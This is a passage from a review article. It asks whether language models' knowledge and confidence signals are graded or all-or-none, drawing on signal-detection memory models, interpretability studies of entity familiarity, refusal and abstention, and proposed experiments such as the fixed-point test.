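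For the instruction-trained models, much of the rise may come from the binning. Cacioli set the bin edges using the answers at a temperature of 1 and kept them for the other temperatures. Answers at low temperatures consist mostly of very probable tokens, so they would crowd into the top few bins and create ties. In the July version, which uses equal-count bins, normalised information changed by less than .03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 for all three instruction-trained models. It changed by .10 for Llama-3 base, so the effect of temperature seems to be real for that model.

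So points from different temperatures do not belong to one ROC, and varying the temperature cannot replace ratings. Instructions to be bold or cautious did not work well either. A cautious instruction made Llama-3 Instruct refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%, and it lowered sensitivity while barely moving the criterion. The risk warnings that Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5 moved its criterion much more. This may be because GPT-5 is far more capable, or because the answer itself stays the same when a model chooses between two labels but can change when the question is open.

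### Knowledge and fluency

To test how much fluent wording affects log-probability, Cacioli had each language model assign probabilities to answers it was given. The signal was the correct answer, in the listed wording with the highest average log-probability. The noise was the wrong answer the model had written itself. In most conditions the correct answers had lower log-probabilities than these errors, and sensitivity was close to zero. When randomly drawn wrong answers replaced the model's own, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 standard deviations.

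Cacioli concludes that log-probability contains information about truth, but that the fluency of self-written errors masks it. The direction of this conclusion is convincing, but both comparisons exaggerate the size of the difference. A language model writes answers to which it assigns high probability, so its own errors have an advantage over any wording from a reference list. Answers drawn at random are at a disadvantage, since many are not even the right kind of answer. In ordinary use, the model writes both the right and the wrong answers, so the confidence ROC depends on a difference somewhere between these two extremes.

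Fluency can also hide a threshold. Suppose that retrieving a fact raises the log-probability of the answer by a fixed amount, and that differences in wording add normally distributed variation. Retrieval would still be all-or-none, but some retrieved answers would fall below the stricter criteria. The retrieved answers and lucky guesses together would follow DeCarlo's mixture model, and the hit rate would not level off as the criterion became stricter. The dual-process model could therefore fit log-probabilities poorly even if it described the network correctly.

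Cacioli planned but did not complete a repeat of the analysis using only the first token's score, which depends less on the wording of the whole answer. But an answer may begin with "The" whether or not the language model can complete it correctly. Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter would further reduce the influence of wording, but would introduce the effects of choice described earlier.

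### Stated confidence is too coarse

Asking for a number avoids the fluency problem but creates another, because the ratings cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence ratings from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42.1% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4%.

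Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those it rated 100. The strictest possible criterion, a rating of 100, accepts about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. No criterion on these ratings can give a false-alarm rate below about 65%, so they provide no data on the part of the ROC where the memory models' predictions differ.

These figures are also incompatible with the AUROC of .79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. A curve whose first point is (.65, .69) can have an area of at most about .57, even if the other ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Calculated separately for each of the three question sets, the limit is still only .58 to .64. Qwen3-30B has the same problem, with a reported AUROC of .74 and a limit of about .64. At least some of the published numbers must be wrong, although the clustering agrees with what others have found.

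Changing the scale helps only a little. With ratings from 0 to 20, the M-ratio rose for all six language models, for example from .92 to .95 for GPT-5.2. Unusual ranges made the ratings worse. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside that range in 21.2% of its replies, and more than half of each model's ratings were still multiples of five.

Where the probabilities are available, researchers could get a finer measure of confidence by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Two replies of 95 could then get different scores, with one that was almost a 90 scoring lower than one that was almost a 100. The preference for round numbers would remain. In the two open language models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five took up 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability on the 0 to 100 scale.

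Servajean and Servajean's 1-to-5 ratings give at most four points on an ROC curve, and often fewer. GPT-5 used the lowest rating only once in each of two tasks. Outside the sentiment task (judging whether a sentence was positive or negative), Mistral-Medium used essentially two ratings, which leaves one useful point. Servajean and Servajean do not report z-ROC slopes, but their sentiment data would be worth fitting because all three language models used the whole scale, and a d′ of about 3.2 over 20,000 sentences implies roughly 1,000 errors for each model.

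Those data contain one hint that confidence involves a separate judgement. When Mistral-Medium and DeepSeek gave an answer the lowest rating, it was wrong more than half the time, although there were only two possible answers. A language model that only lacked evidence should still have been right about half the time. Servajean and Servajean point out that some combinations of response bias and criteria can produce the same result. Alternatively, the language models may sometimes have detected their mistakes after answering. Either way, the effect is small, because only 1.9% of Mistral's answers and 0.8% of DeepSeek's received the lowest rating.

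### Larger and newer language models

There appear to be no published z-ROC slopes for language models much larger than Cacioli's, which were small even by the standards of 2024, when they were released. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), the broadest recent study of self-knowledge, cannot provide any. It tested 20 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 524 questions. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it.

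Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 39 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw the wrong ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. These differences matter to users, but two yes-or-no decisions give at most two points on a curve, too few to show its shape. Gemini may have had information about its errors that did not appear because its criterion for keeping answers was too lenient.

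Ranjan and colleagues collected ratings on a six-point scale and drew source-memory ROCs, but only one of their six language models would be useful for testing whether a source ROC is straight. Without feedback, most had a d′ near zero after a delay, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.01 with the shorter list and 1.62 with the longer one. Feedback on the shorter list raised Llama's d′ to 2.28 but lowered the AUROC of its confidence to .34, so the model tended to be more confident when wrong. A curve built from those ratings would have an odd shape that reflected the ratings more than the memory.

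*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a graded signal, though its test does not use the shape of the ROC. It measured the difference between the network's scores for two possible answers. The sign of this difference determines the choice, and its size serves as confidence. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B judged which of two cities had the larger population, over 50,000 pairs, and was right 61.8% of the time. As the difference in population grew, confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones.

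A graded account predicts this pattern. When the evidence strongly favours one city, an error occurs only if noise pushes the signal past the point where the choice changes. The signal will usually end up just past that point, so confidence in the error should be lower. In the two-high-threshold model, making the cities more different should reduce the number of errors but not confidence in those that remain, by the same reasoning that Kellen and Klauer applied to missed words. Gemma 3 12B showed the fall in confidence even more clearly, so the simplest discrete-state model predicts these results poorly.

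The result applies to comparisons between two quantities, but may not apply to the retrieval of single facts. Even if a language model's retrieval of each city's rough population were all-or-none, the difference between the two figures would still vary continuously. The same pattern appeared in most tests with simple images, but not when Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 about blurred pictures of several objects. In that task, confidence in wrong answers stayed level or rose slightly as the pictures became clearer. The two-high-threshold model predicts that it would stay level, but they caution that the graded account makes no firm prediction here, because blur removes information without favouring either answer.

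Another of their experiments provides a rare measurement at the strict end of a curve. Qwen judged which of two patches had the higher contrast and could then withhold its answer. It gave its answer on only 12.3% of trials and was right on 99.95% of those, compared with 92.2% of all trials. This corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about .0008 and a hit rate of .13. At that false-alarm rate, two normal distributions with equal spread and the AUROC of .907 that Kumaran and colleagues report for this task would give a hit rate of about .10. If Qwen had an all-or-none component that always led it to give its answer, that component could account for at most 13% of its right answers. The false-alarm rate must be based on very few errors, and the task doesn't involve memory for facts. A similar test with trivia questions, however, would cover the region that Cacioli's eight bins miss.

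## What internal signals in language models look like

Researchers can read a language model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, and change them to see how the answer changes. If the signal is all-or-none, or gated, some internal quantity should be on or off, and further variation in it should make no difference, whereas a graded signal should take intermediate values that have intermediate effects.

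### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for gating. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 language models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

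They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of many thousands of features, nearly all of which are off at any moment. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

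These features affect the answer by changing how the network looks up facts. Early attention heads (components that move information between tokens) gather the whole name at its last token, where the known or unknown feature becomes active. Later heads attend to that token and carry facts about the entity to the place where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown feature, the later heads attended less to the name, even when the name was famous. Adding the known feature made them attend to it more.

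The features also influence refusals. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma, adding the unknown feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities, and removing that feature's direction from the network's weights lowered the rate sharply. Adding the known feature lowered the rate only slightly. The larger Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

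This looks like a gate, but parts of the method would produce an on-off pattern even from a graded signal. The autoencoder calculates a weighted sum s for each feature and sets the feature to zero unless s exceeds a learned cut-off θ:

feature activity = s if s > θ, otherwise 0.

If θ is 5, sums of 4.9 and 5.1 become 0 and 5.1, although the network's own activations hardly differ. Discarding the entities between known and unknown also removes the cases that would best distinguish a gate from a graded signal. Suppose the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across entities, and the language model answers four questions about each. It would get exactly one answer right for a fifth of the entities, and these would be discarded. The rest would form an unknown group with an average chance of .17 and a known group with an average of .67, even though the underlying scale has no threshold.

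The interventions were also about twice the normal size of the activations. They show the effect of forcing the feature far beyond its usual range, but not the effect of small differences within that range.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a graded signal. One feature in an earlier chat version of Gemma responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as "reasons unknown". It was more active on average before wrong answers than before right ones, and its activity predicted correctness with an AUROC of .73. According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Gottesman and Geva showed in 2024 that probes on an entity's name can predict how accurately a language model will answer questions about it. The 2026 paper also argues that if a familiarity score rises steadily with an entity's popularity, near-perfect separation of real from invented names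 only means the comparison was easy.

### A default refusal that known names suppress

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude apologised that it could not find a sports figure of that name. They then asked the same about Michael Jordan. Their account of the two replies has four steps:

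1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question also activates features that favour naming a sport. For Batkin, the push towards refusal outweighs them.
4. For Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, so the answer "Basketball" comes through.

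To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, so activating these features is enough to remove the refusal. The reverse tests were less successful. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Jordan only sometimes made Claude give uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical", and activating the "unknown name" features did not produce a refusal. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

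Some of their results suggest the suppression is graded, and they did not show that it is all-or-none. For Jordan, the "can't answer" features were "either inactive or more weakly active" than for Batkin. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, but more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them raised the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually caused a refusal. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the "known answer" features was active, and activating them more strongly had a steadily larger effect.

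A simple formula with invented numbers shows how a graded signal could produce these results:

"can't answer" activity = 5 − known-name activity, or 0 if that is negative.

If the known-name activity is 0 for Batson, 3 for Karpathy and 8 for Jordan, the "can't answer" activity is 5, 2 and 0. With a criterion at 3, Claude would refuse only the question about Batson. The default is then a constant and suppression subtracts from it, although the reply is either a refusal or an answer.

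The formula loses information at one end, because names with an activity of 6 and 8 both give zero. This can change the shape of the ROC. Suppose that 40% of real names have an activity above 5 and no invented names do. An ROC based on "can't answer" activity would then start at (0, .40) and curve upwards, like the dual-process model with R = .40. But the network would contain only a graded familiarity signal, which a later step on the path to the answer cuts off at zero.

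The Karpathy example also resembles familiarity without recollection in humans. The name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, but Claude did not retrieve a paper that Karpathy had written. If this is typical, the mechanism responds to familiarity with the name, and errors occur when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. However, this is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues chose to present cases where their method worked. It gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

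*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something prevents it, so not every language model refuses by default. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about the period after its knowledge cutoff. A search through 32,768 features found several connected with refusal but none that marked wrong answers in general. The default may therefore depend on how developers trained the model to decline questions.

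### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and others, provides stronger evidence for a graded signal. The researchers gave several language models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match actual accuracy. In the second round, the models could also abstain, which GPT-4o did on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of when it abstained, ahead of question difficulty, wording and the availability of relevant background information.

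With C for confidence in percent, the fitted curve for GPT-4o is approximately

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 77) / 20)).

GPT-4o would abstain on 73% of questions when its confidence is 57%, on 50% when it is 77%, and on 27% when it is 97%. The researchers contrast this gradual change with an all-or-nothing rule.

However, the curve can be gradual across many questions even if the signal is not graded on each one. If GPT-4o abstained whenever it failed to retrieve the answer, the curve would only show how often retrieval fails at each level of confidence. A sharp criterion could also produce nearly the same curve if the confidence behind the second decision differed from the measured confidence by a random error with a standard deviation of about 34 points. Some error of this kind is likely, since the most probable real answer changed between rounds for 18% of questions.

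The researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations for 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The largest change towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the largest change towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Smaller changes had intermediate effects.

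These changes were at most 6% of the normal size of the activations, compared with about 200% in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. If the signal is graded, small changes should have a steadily increasing effect, as they did here. But this effect is also an average across questions, and the model could still switch abruptly from abstaining to answering at a different point for each question.

It is also unclear whether the researchers changed confidence or the tendency to abstain. They selected the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activations partly reflects the decision itself. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. But Gemma picks its most probable option, so the shift in probability is almost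 the same thing as the decision.

The published accuracies allow a rough comparison with a moving criterion. Of the answers Gemma gave under the strongest push to answer, about 40% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones remained under the strongest push to abstain. If the pushes did not change the answers themselves, this corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2. The pushes thus mainly changed how often Gemma answered and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's confidence was not very informative to begin with (AUROC = .62).

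Abstention rates can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. GPT-4o did abstain more as the cut-off rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a cut-off of only about 46%.

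Gemma and the other language models in the Google DeepMind study may have more than one graded signal. Their stated confidence and answer probabilities correlated at only about .3 to .4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. In Gemma, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in answer probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that information about confidence collects at the line break after an answer, before the prompt has asked for a rating. A stated rating therefore seems to draw on something the network computed before the request. But these two partly separate signals can't be equated with recollection and familiarity, because neither has been shown to have a threshold.

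### A graded signal behind a constant answer

A language model can also have a graded signal that does not affect its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid, usually a switch between positive and negative. Qwen answered YES to all 1,200.

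Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the network's score for YES minus its score for NO. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of .887. But all the margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer changes. In signal detection terms, Qwen's margins separated the two kinds of conclusion fairly well, but its criterion was so lenient that Qwen accepted all of them.

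Moving the criterion fixed most of the problem. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new cut-off to 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin, in standard deviations above zero | 4.64 | 0.01 |
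| Share of positive margins | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | .880 | .893 |
| Accuracy of the answers | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples lowered the margins but mostly kept their order (rank correlation .79). Across 90 combinations of language model and prompt, accuracy depended mostly on how far the average margin was from zero.

The published figures also allow a rough check of the signal's shape. The mean margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. Two normal distributions with equal spread and this d′ would give an AUROC of Φ(1.72 / √2) = .888 and a best possible accuracy of Φ(1.72 / 2) = 80.5%, both very close to the observed values. A single-high-threshold model with the same AUROC would allow an accuracy of 88.7%, well above the observed value. But a two-high-threshold model matches both observed values with detection rates of 62% for valid conclusions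 and 41% for invalid ones, or the reverse. The result is evidence against a single high threshold, but not against discrete states in general.

This experiment tested logic, not memory for facts, and used a very small language model. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did not have the problem and answered 93.2% correctly. Still, the experiment shows that a language model that always gives the same answer may have a usable internal signal. A default refusal could hide graded knowledge in the same way.

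### Words that a language model cannot produce

All these signals could still be measures of one underlying strength. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea, whether signals that predict a failure also distinguish between kinds of failure. They gave six language models definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words and asked for the word. A model failed on a word if none of its 21 attempts was right. They then asked the model to pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. The word counted as recognised if the model chose correctly at least three times, and as unrecognised if it did so at most once.

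In one example, the definition described "unilateralism", but Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It picked "unilateralism" in all four orders of the recognition test. When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese. The table shows the range of AUROCs for each signal across four of the language models and both languages.

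| Signal | Failure or success | Recognised or unrecognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the sampled answers (entropy) | .73 to .81 | .46 to .66 |
| P(True) for the answer given | .72 to .84 | .47 to .61 |
| Probe on the activations | .58 to .72 | .49 to .62 |
| Stated confidence before answering | .50 to .59 | .48 to .56 |

If a single strength determined whether a model could produce a word and whether it could recognise it, with recognition requiring less strength, the values in the last column should have been higher. In Chinese, the language models failed on about 64% of the words on average, and about 10% of all words were unrecognised failures. If strength is normally distributed and P(True) is a noisy measure of it that predicts failure with an AUROC of .78, P(True) should distinguish recognised from unrecognised failures with an AUROC of about .75. The highest observed value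 was .61.

These results may show only that a language model's confidence in one answer is a poor guide to its knowledge of another. P(True) and the variety of the answers concern the answers the model gave, whereas recognition concerns a different word. Qwen could be equally sure of "isolationism" whether or not it had stored "unilateralism". This would be true even if all knowledge were graded and of one kind, so it is a simpler explanation than the one the results seem to suggest, in which one process determines whether the model has the word and another determines whether it can produce it.

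The two groups of failures also overlap. When Xia and colleagues supplied the correct first letter, the language models produced 63% of the recognised English words and 49% of the unrecognised ones. When given the first character in Chinese, they produced 36% and 25%. A second round of attempts without a hint recovered only 11% of the English failures and 5% of the Chinese ones. Many of the unrecognised words were therefore probably available to the models, although the hint may also have helped them search for a word that fitted. A language model can also pass the recognition test when the word is unavailable, by choosing the option that best fits the definition. Both kinds of sorting error would make the two groups look more alike and lower the AUROC.

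There were also few unrecognised words, only 18 to 41 for each language model in English. Xia and colleagues say this makes the probe's failure to separate the groups inconclusive. They think the availability of an answer probably varies continuously, and they describe their categories as "regions rather than kinds". Their experiment gives some reason to measure availability separately from confidence, but little reason to think either is all-or-none.

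### Limits of probes

Training a probe with only the labels "right" and "wrong" rewards it for separating the two groups but not for preserving differences within them, such as the difference between well-known and barely known facts, which both count as right. The spread of scores among right answers, which affects the z-ROC slope, therefore depends partly on how the probe was trained.

A probe trained on too few examples can produce two groups that don't exist in the data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* analysed sets of activations from Qwen3-1.7B that each contain 2,048 numbers. With that many inputs and only 1,000 training questions, a linear probe can almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. A plot of the training scores would show two clean clusters that disappear when the probe is tested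 on new questions.

Probes can also hide a gate, as differences in wording can. A probe adds up many features, and the sum of many independent parts tends towards a normal distribution. Suppose 100 irrelevant, independent features are each on half the time, and each adds 0.2 to the score when on. Their total has a standard deviation of 1. If retrieval adds 2 to the score of every right answer and nothing to the wrong ones, the scores will look like two overlapping normal distributions with a d′ of 2, even though every part of the score is either on or off.

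A probe may also measure how hard the question is rather than what the language model knows. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the best predictor of whether a language model would fail on a word was how many of the other five models had failed on it, with an AUROC of .86 to .93, far above the probes. For Chinese words, even a few simple properties such as frequency and length predicted failure better than every probe.

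Surface features of the text can have the same effect. When Villuri and colleagues had language models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answers, such as length, predicted correctness better than a probe did in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 (an AUROC of .95 against .82 under strict scoring). In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes to read how well evidence supports a medical claim. The probes worked to some extent in all 22 language models (median AUROC .72), but they relied largely on wording and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems. The ROC curve from such a probe could be straight or curved because of the mix of questions, regardless of how the network retrieves an answer.

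Finally, the network may not use the information that a probe finds. In Qwen3-1.7B, a group of features accompanied refusals, but only one, which produces the refusal's opening word, accounted for the causal effect. Changing the activations is a better test than reading them, but a large enough change can alter the answer through a route that the network rarely uses. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) therefore examines separately whether Gemma itself relies on the features that Ferrando and colleagues used to steer it. In Gemma 3 27B, the Google DeepMind researchers found that a probe could predict slightly whether the model's answer would be right. Once they had accounted for stated confidence and answer probability, however, the probe's remaining information did not predict whether the model would abstain.

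## Experiments that would separate the accounts

The memory models disagree about whether stronger knowledge means more retrieved facts or more evidence for each fact. Researchers could test this without relying on the shape of one curve, either by controlling how well a language model learns each fact or by raising and lowering its internal signal. Nobody appears to have run any of the five tests below in full on a language model, but much of what they need already exists. Researchers have trained language models on invented facts, each shown a known number of times, and have changed internal signals in steps.

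### The fixed-point property

Suppose that a share p of facts belongs to one group, whose scores on some signal have density g₁, and the rest belong to another group with density g₂. The density for all the facts together is

f(x) = p × g₁(x) + (1 − p) × g₂(x).

Falmagne pointed out in 1968 that if an experiment changes only p, the curves of f from all the conditions pass through the same point. Where the two densities cross, they have the same height, k. At that score, f is p × k + (1 − p) × k, which equals k for every value of p.

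The next table shows the heights of the combined density. Unretrieved facts have a mean score of 0, retrieved facts have a mean of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | 20% retrieved | 50% retrieved | 80% retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .33 | .23 | .12 |
| 1 | .24 | .24 | .24 |
| 2 | .12 | .23 | .33 |

A single graded signal normally has no such point. Take three normal distributions with the same means as these mixtures (0.4, 1.0 and 1.6) and standard deviations that grow from 1.1 to 1.25 to 1.4. The lower two curves cross at 0.96, the upper two at 1.60 and the outer two at 1.22. (Each pair also crosses around −4.3, where there are practically no facts.)

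Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, proposed the test for recognition memory and knew of no experiment that had tried it. Nobody can observe the strength of a person's memory, so Ashby suggests using response times instead, on the assumption that people decide faster when strength is further from the criterion. ROCs can also share a crossing point, but only if the cumulative distributions of the two groups cross. If the strong group has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and the weak group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.1, every ROC passes through roughly (.80, .95). With equal spreads, as in DeCarlo's standard mixture model, the ROCs never cross.

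In a network, a probe gives every question a score that researchers can read directly. Stretching the scale of that score changes the height of all the curves at a given point by the same factor. Any curves that met before still meet, so Rouder and colleagues' objection to comparing spreads does not apply. Random error in the probe is also harmless if it is the same in every condition, because a mixture with independent noise added is still a mixture.

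The shared-point property constrains the dual-process model less. In the model's original form, recollection has no strength value, so only familiarity has a density curve. If recollection rises from 20% to 80%, that curve shrinks to a quarter of its height everywhere, and the curves from before and after never meet. A probe might give recollected facts ordinary scores. The curves would then cross, but they would all pass through the same point only if familiarity stayed constant. In people, repetition seems to strengthen familiarity as well as recollection. If extra training does the same in language models, the shared point disappears even though recollection is still all-or-none.

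With three conditions, fixed groups also require the middle curve to be a weighted average of the outer two, with the same weight at every score. This requirement is stronger than a shared point, and it can be checked whether or not the curves cross. In the table, each entry in the 50% column is the average of the entries on either side. In the graded example, averaging the outer two curves gives a standard deviation of 1.39, but the middle curve's is 1.25. With 1,000 facts in each condition, that difference is about four times its standard error.

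van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton (2016), in *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data*, describe three ways the test can mislead. Conditions that hardly differ will seem to share a crossing point, so researchers must first show that the distributions differ. If the two groups are far apart, the combined density has two humps and little data between them, which makes the crossing hard to locate. And if the manipulation changes the groups themselves as well as their sizes, a real mixture can fail the test.

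The third problem seriously weakened the test in a trial on real data. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, took response times from 44 people who had followed two different instructions for choosing between lotteries, and mixed them in known proportions. The test separated changing mixtures from unchanging ones with an area under the curve of only about .64, where chance is .5. When the conditions came from different parts of the session, so that practice had also changed people's speed, the test did no better than chance. A language model can supply far more than 40 trials per condition, but inserting some facts early in training and others late would create an effect similar to practice.

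A graded signal can also look like a mixture if its spread is largest in the middle condition. With standard deviations of 1.28, 1.41 and 1.28, the three crossings in the example fall at 0.97, 1.00 and 1.03, which pass the averaging check almost perfectly. There is no reason to expect encoding variability to make the spread shrink again, but learning that reaches a ceiling could, so the best-learned condition should stay well below the ceiling.

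Ashby argues that a positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because a single process should pass the test only by coincidence, while a mixture can fail it for many reasons. Even a positive result would not rule out DeCarlo's model, because the property holds whether or not the differences within each group carry information.

### Very low false-alarm rates

At a false-alarm rate of .001, the rival models fitted to the same students predicted hit rates of .27 and .07 or less. Testing the models at such low rates requires a finely graded signal and many wrong answers. To leave 50 wrong answers above the criterion, researchers need 5,000 wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of .01 and 50,000 at .001. As the false-alarm rate approaches zero, the hit rate should level off under the original dual-process model and keep falling under the unequal-variance, mixture and some-or-none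 models.

The main difficulty is labeling answers correctly. Suppose the true hit rate at the strict criterion is .27 and the true false-alarm rate is .001. If 1% of the answers marked wrong are really a random sample of right ones, the measured false-alarm rate is .0037, nearly four times the true rate. Even 0.1% would raise it by about a quarter. Automatic judges are much less accurate than this. When three annotators audited the judge that Xia and colleagues used, their majority agreed with it on 92% to 96% of decisions about synonyms, paraphrases and definitions written by the language models, but on only 66% of decisions about whether a definition fitted just one word.

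People would therefore have to check every answer the scorer marks as wrong above the strict criterion, which is feasible because there are at most a few hundred. They would also need to check a sample of the confident answers marked as right, because even a few missed errors matter at these rates.

Using invented facts avoids most of this work. A researcher can train a language model on some invented statements, hold back 50,000 others of the same kind, and then ask the model whether each statement is true. The held-back statements are noise items because the model never saw them, and nobody has to grade open-ended answers. The signal would be the log-odds of "yes", recorded at full precision because rounding many probabilities to exactly 1 would create ties and therefore a false plateau.

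A real plateau would not prove that retrieval is all-or-none. If strength in the strong group were graded, with a mean five standard deviations above the noise mean, 97% of the group would still pass a criterion with a false-alarm rate of .001. A hit rate that kept falling as the criterion became stricter would be more decisive, at least against all-or-none recollection that always produces the highest confidence.

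This test has so far only been proposed for factual knowledge. The nearest published result comes from the contrast task in which Qwen withheld most of its answers, and that task did not involve memory for facts.

### Invented facts with known exposure

Researchers could create the conditions for the fixed-point test by controlling how often a network sees each fact during training. They would invent several thousand facts, randomly assign each a number of exposures, train the network, and record the distribution of the same signal at each exposure level. If the signal comes from a probe, they should train the probe on separate facts so that it cannot create the two groups it is meant to detect.

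| Account | Effect of more exposures | Shared crossing point? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete states | More facts join a fixed "retrieved" group | Yes |
| Mixture model | More facts join a strong group with graded scores | Yes, if the groups keep their means |
| Dual-process model | More facts are recollected and the rest become more familiar | Not if familiarity rises |
| Unequal-variance model | One distribution moves up and may widen | Only by coincidence |

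The closest existing experiment is about transfer between languages. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to the training text of language models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. One fact was that "Arqous" is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, in short, differently worded documents. In a separate English-only check, accuracy on four-option questions rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%, steeply at first, then levelling off at around 1,000 exposures.

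Gaber and colleagues report average accuracy, which cannot separate the accounts. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, more facts may have become fully retrievable, or all of them may have become somewhat stronger. But their design would suit the test well. In the ordinary English–Arabic version, an exposure in one language was worth only about 1% of an exposure in the other. Ignoring the Arabic exposures would therefore give researchers 512 facts at each English level, enough to detect the earlier example's difference in spread at about three standard errors. Training the smaller network took 24 GPU-hours, so they could also repeat the run with the facts assigned to different levels.

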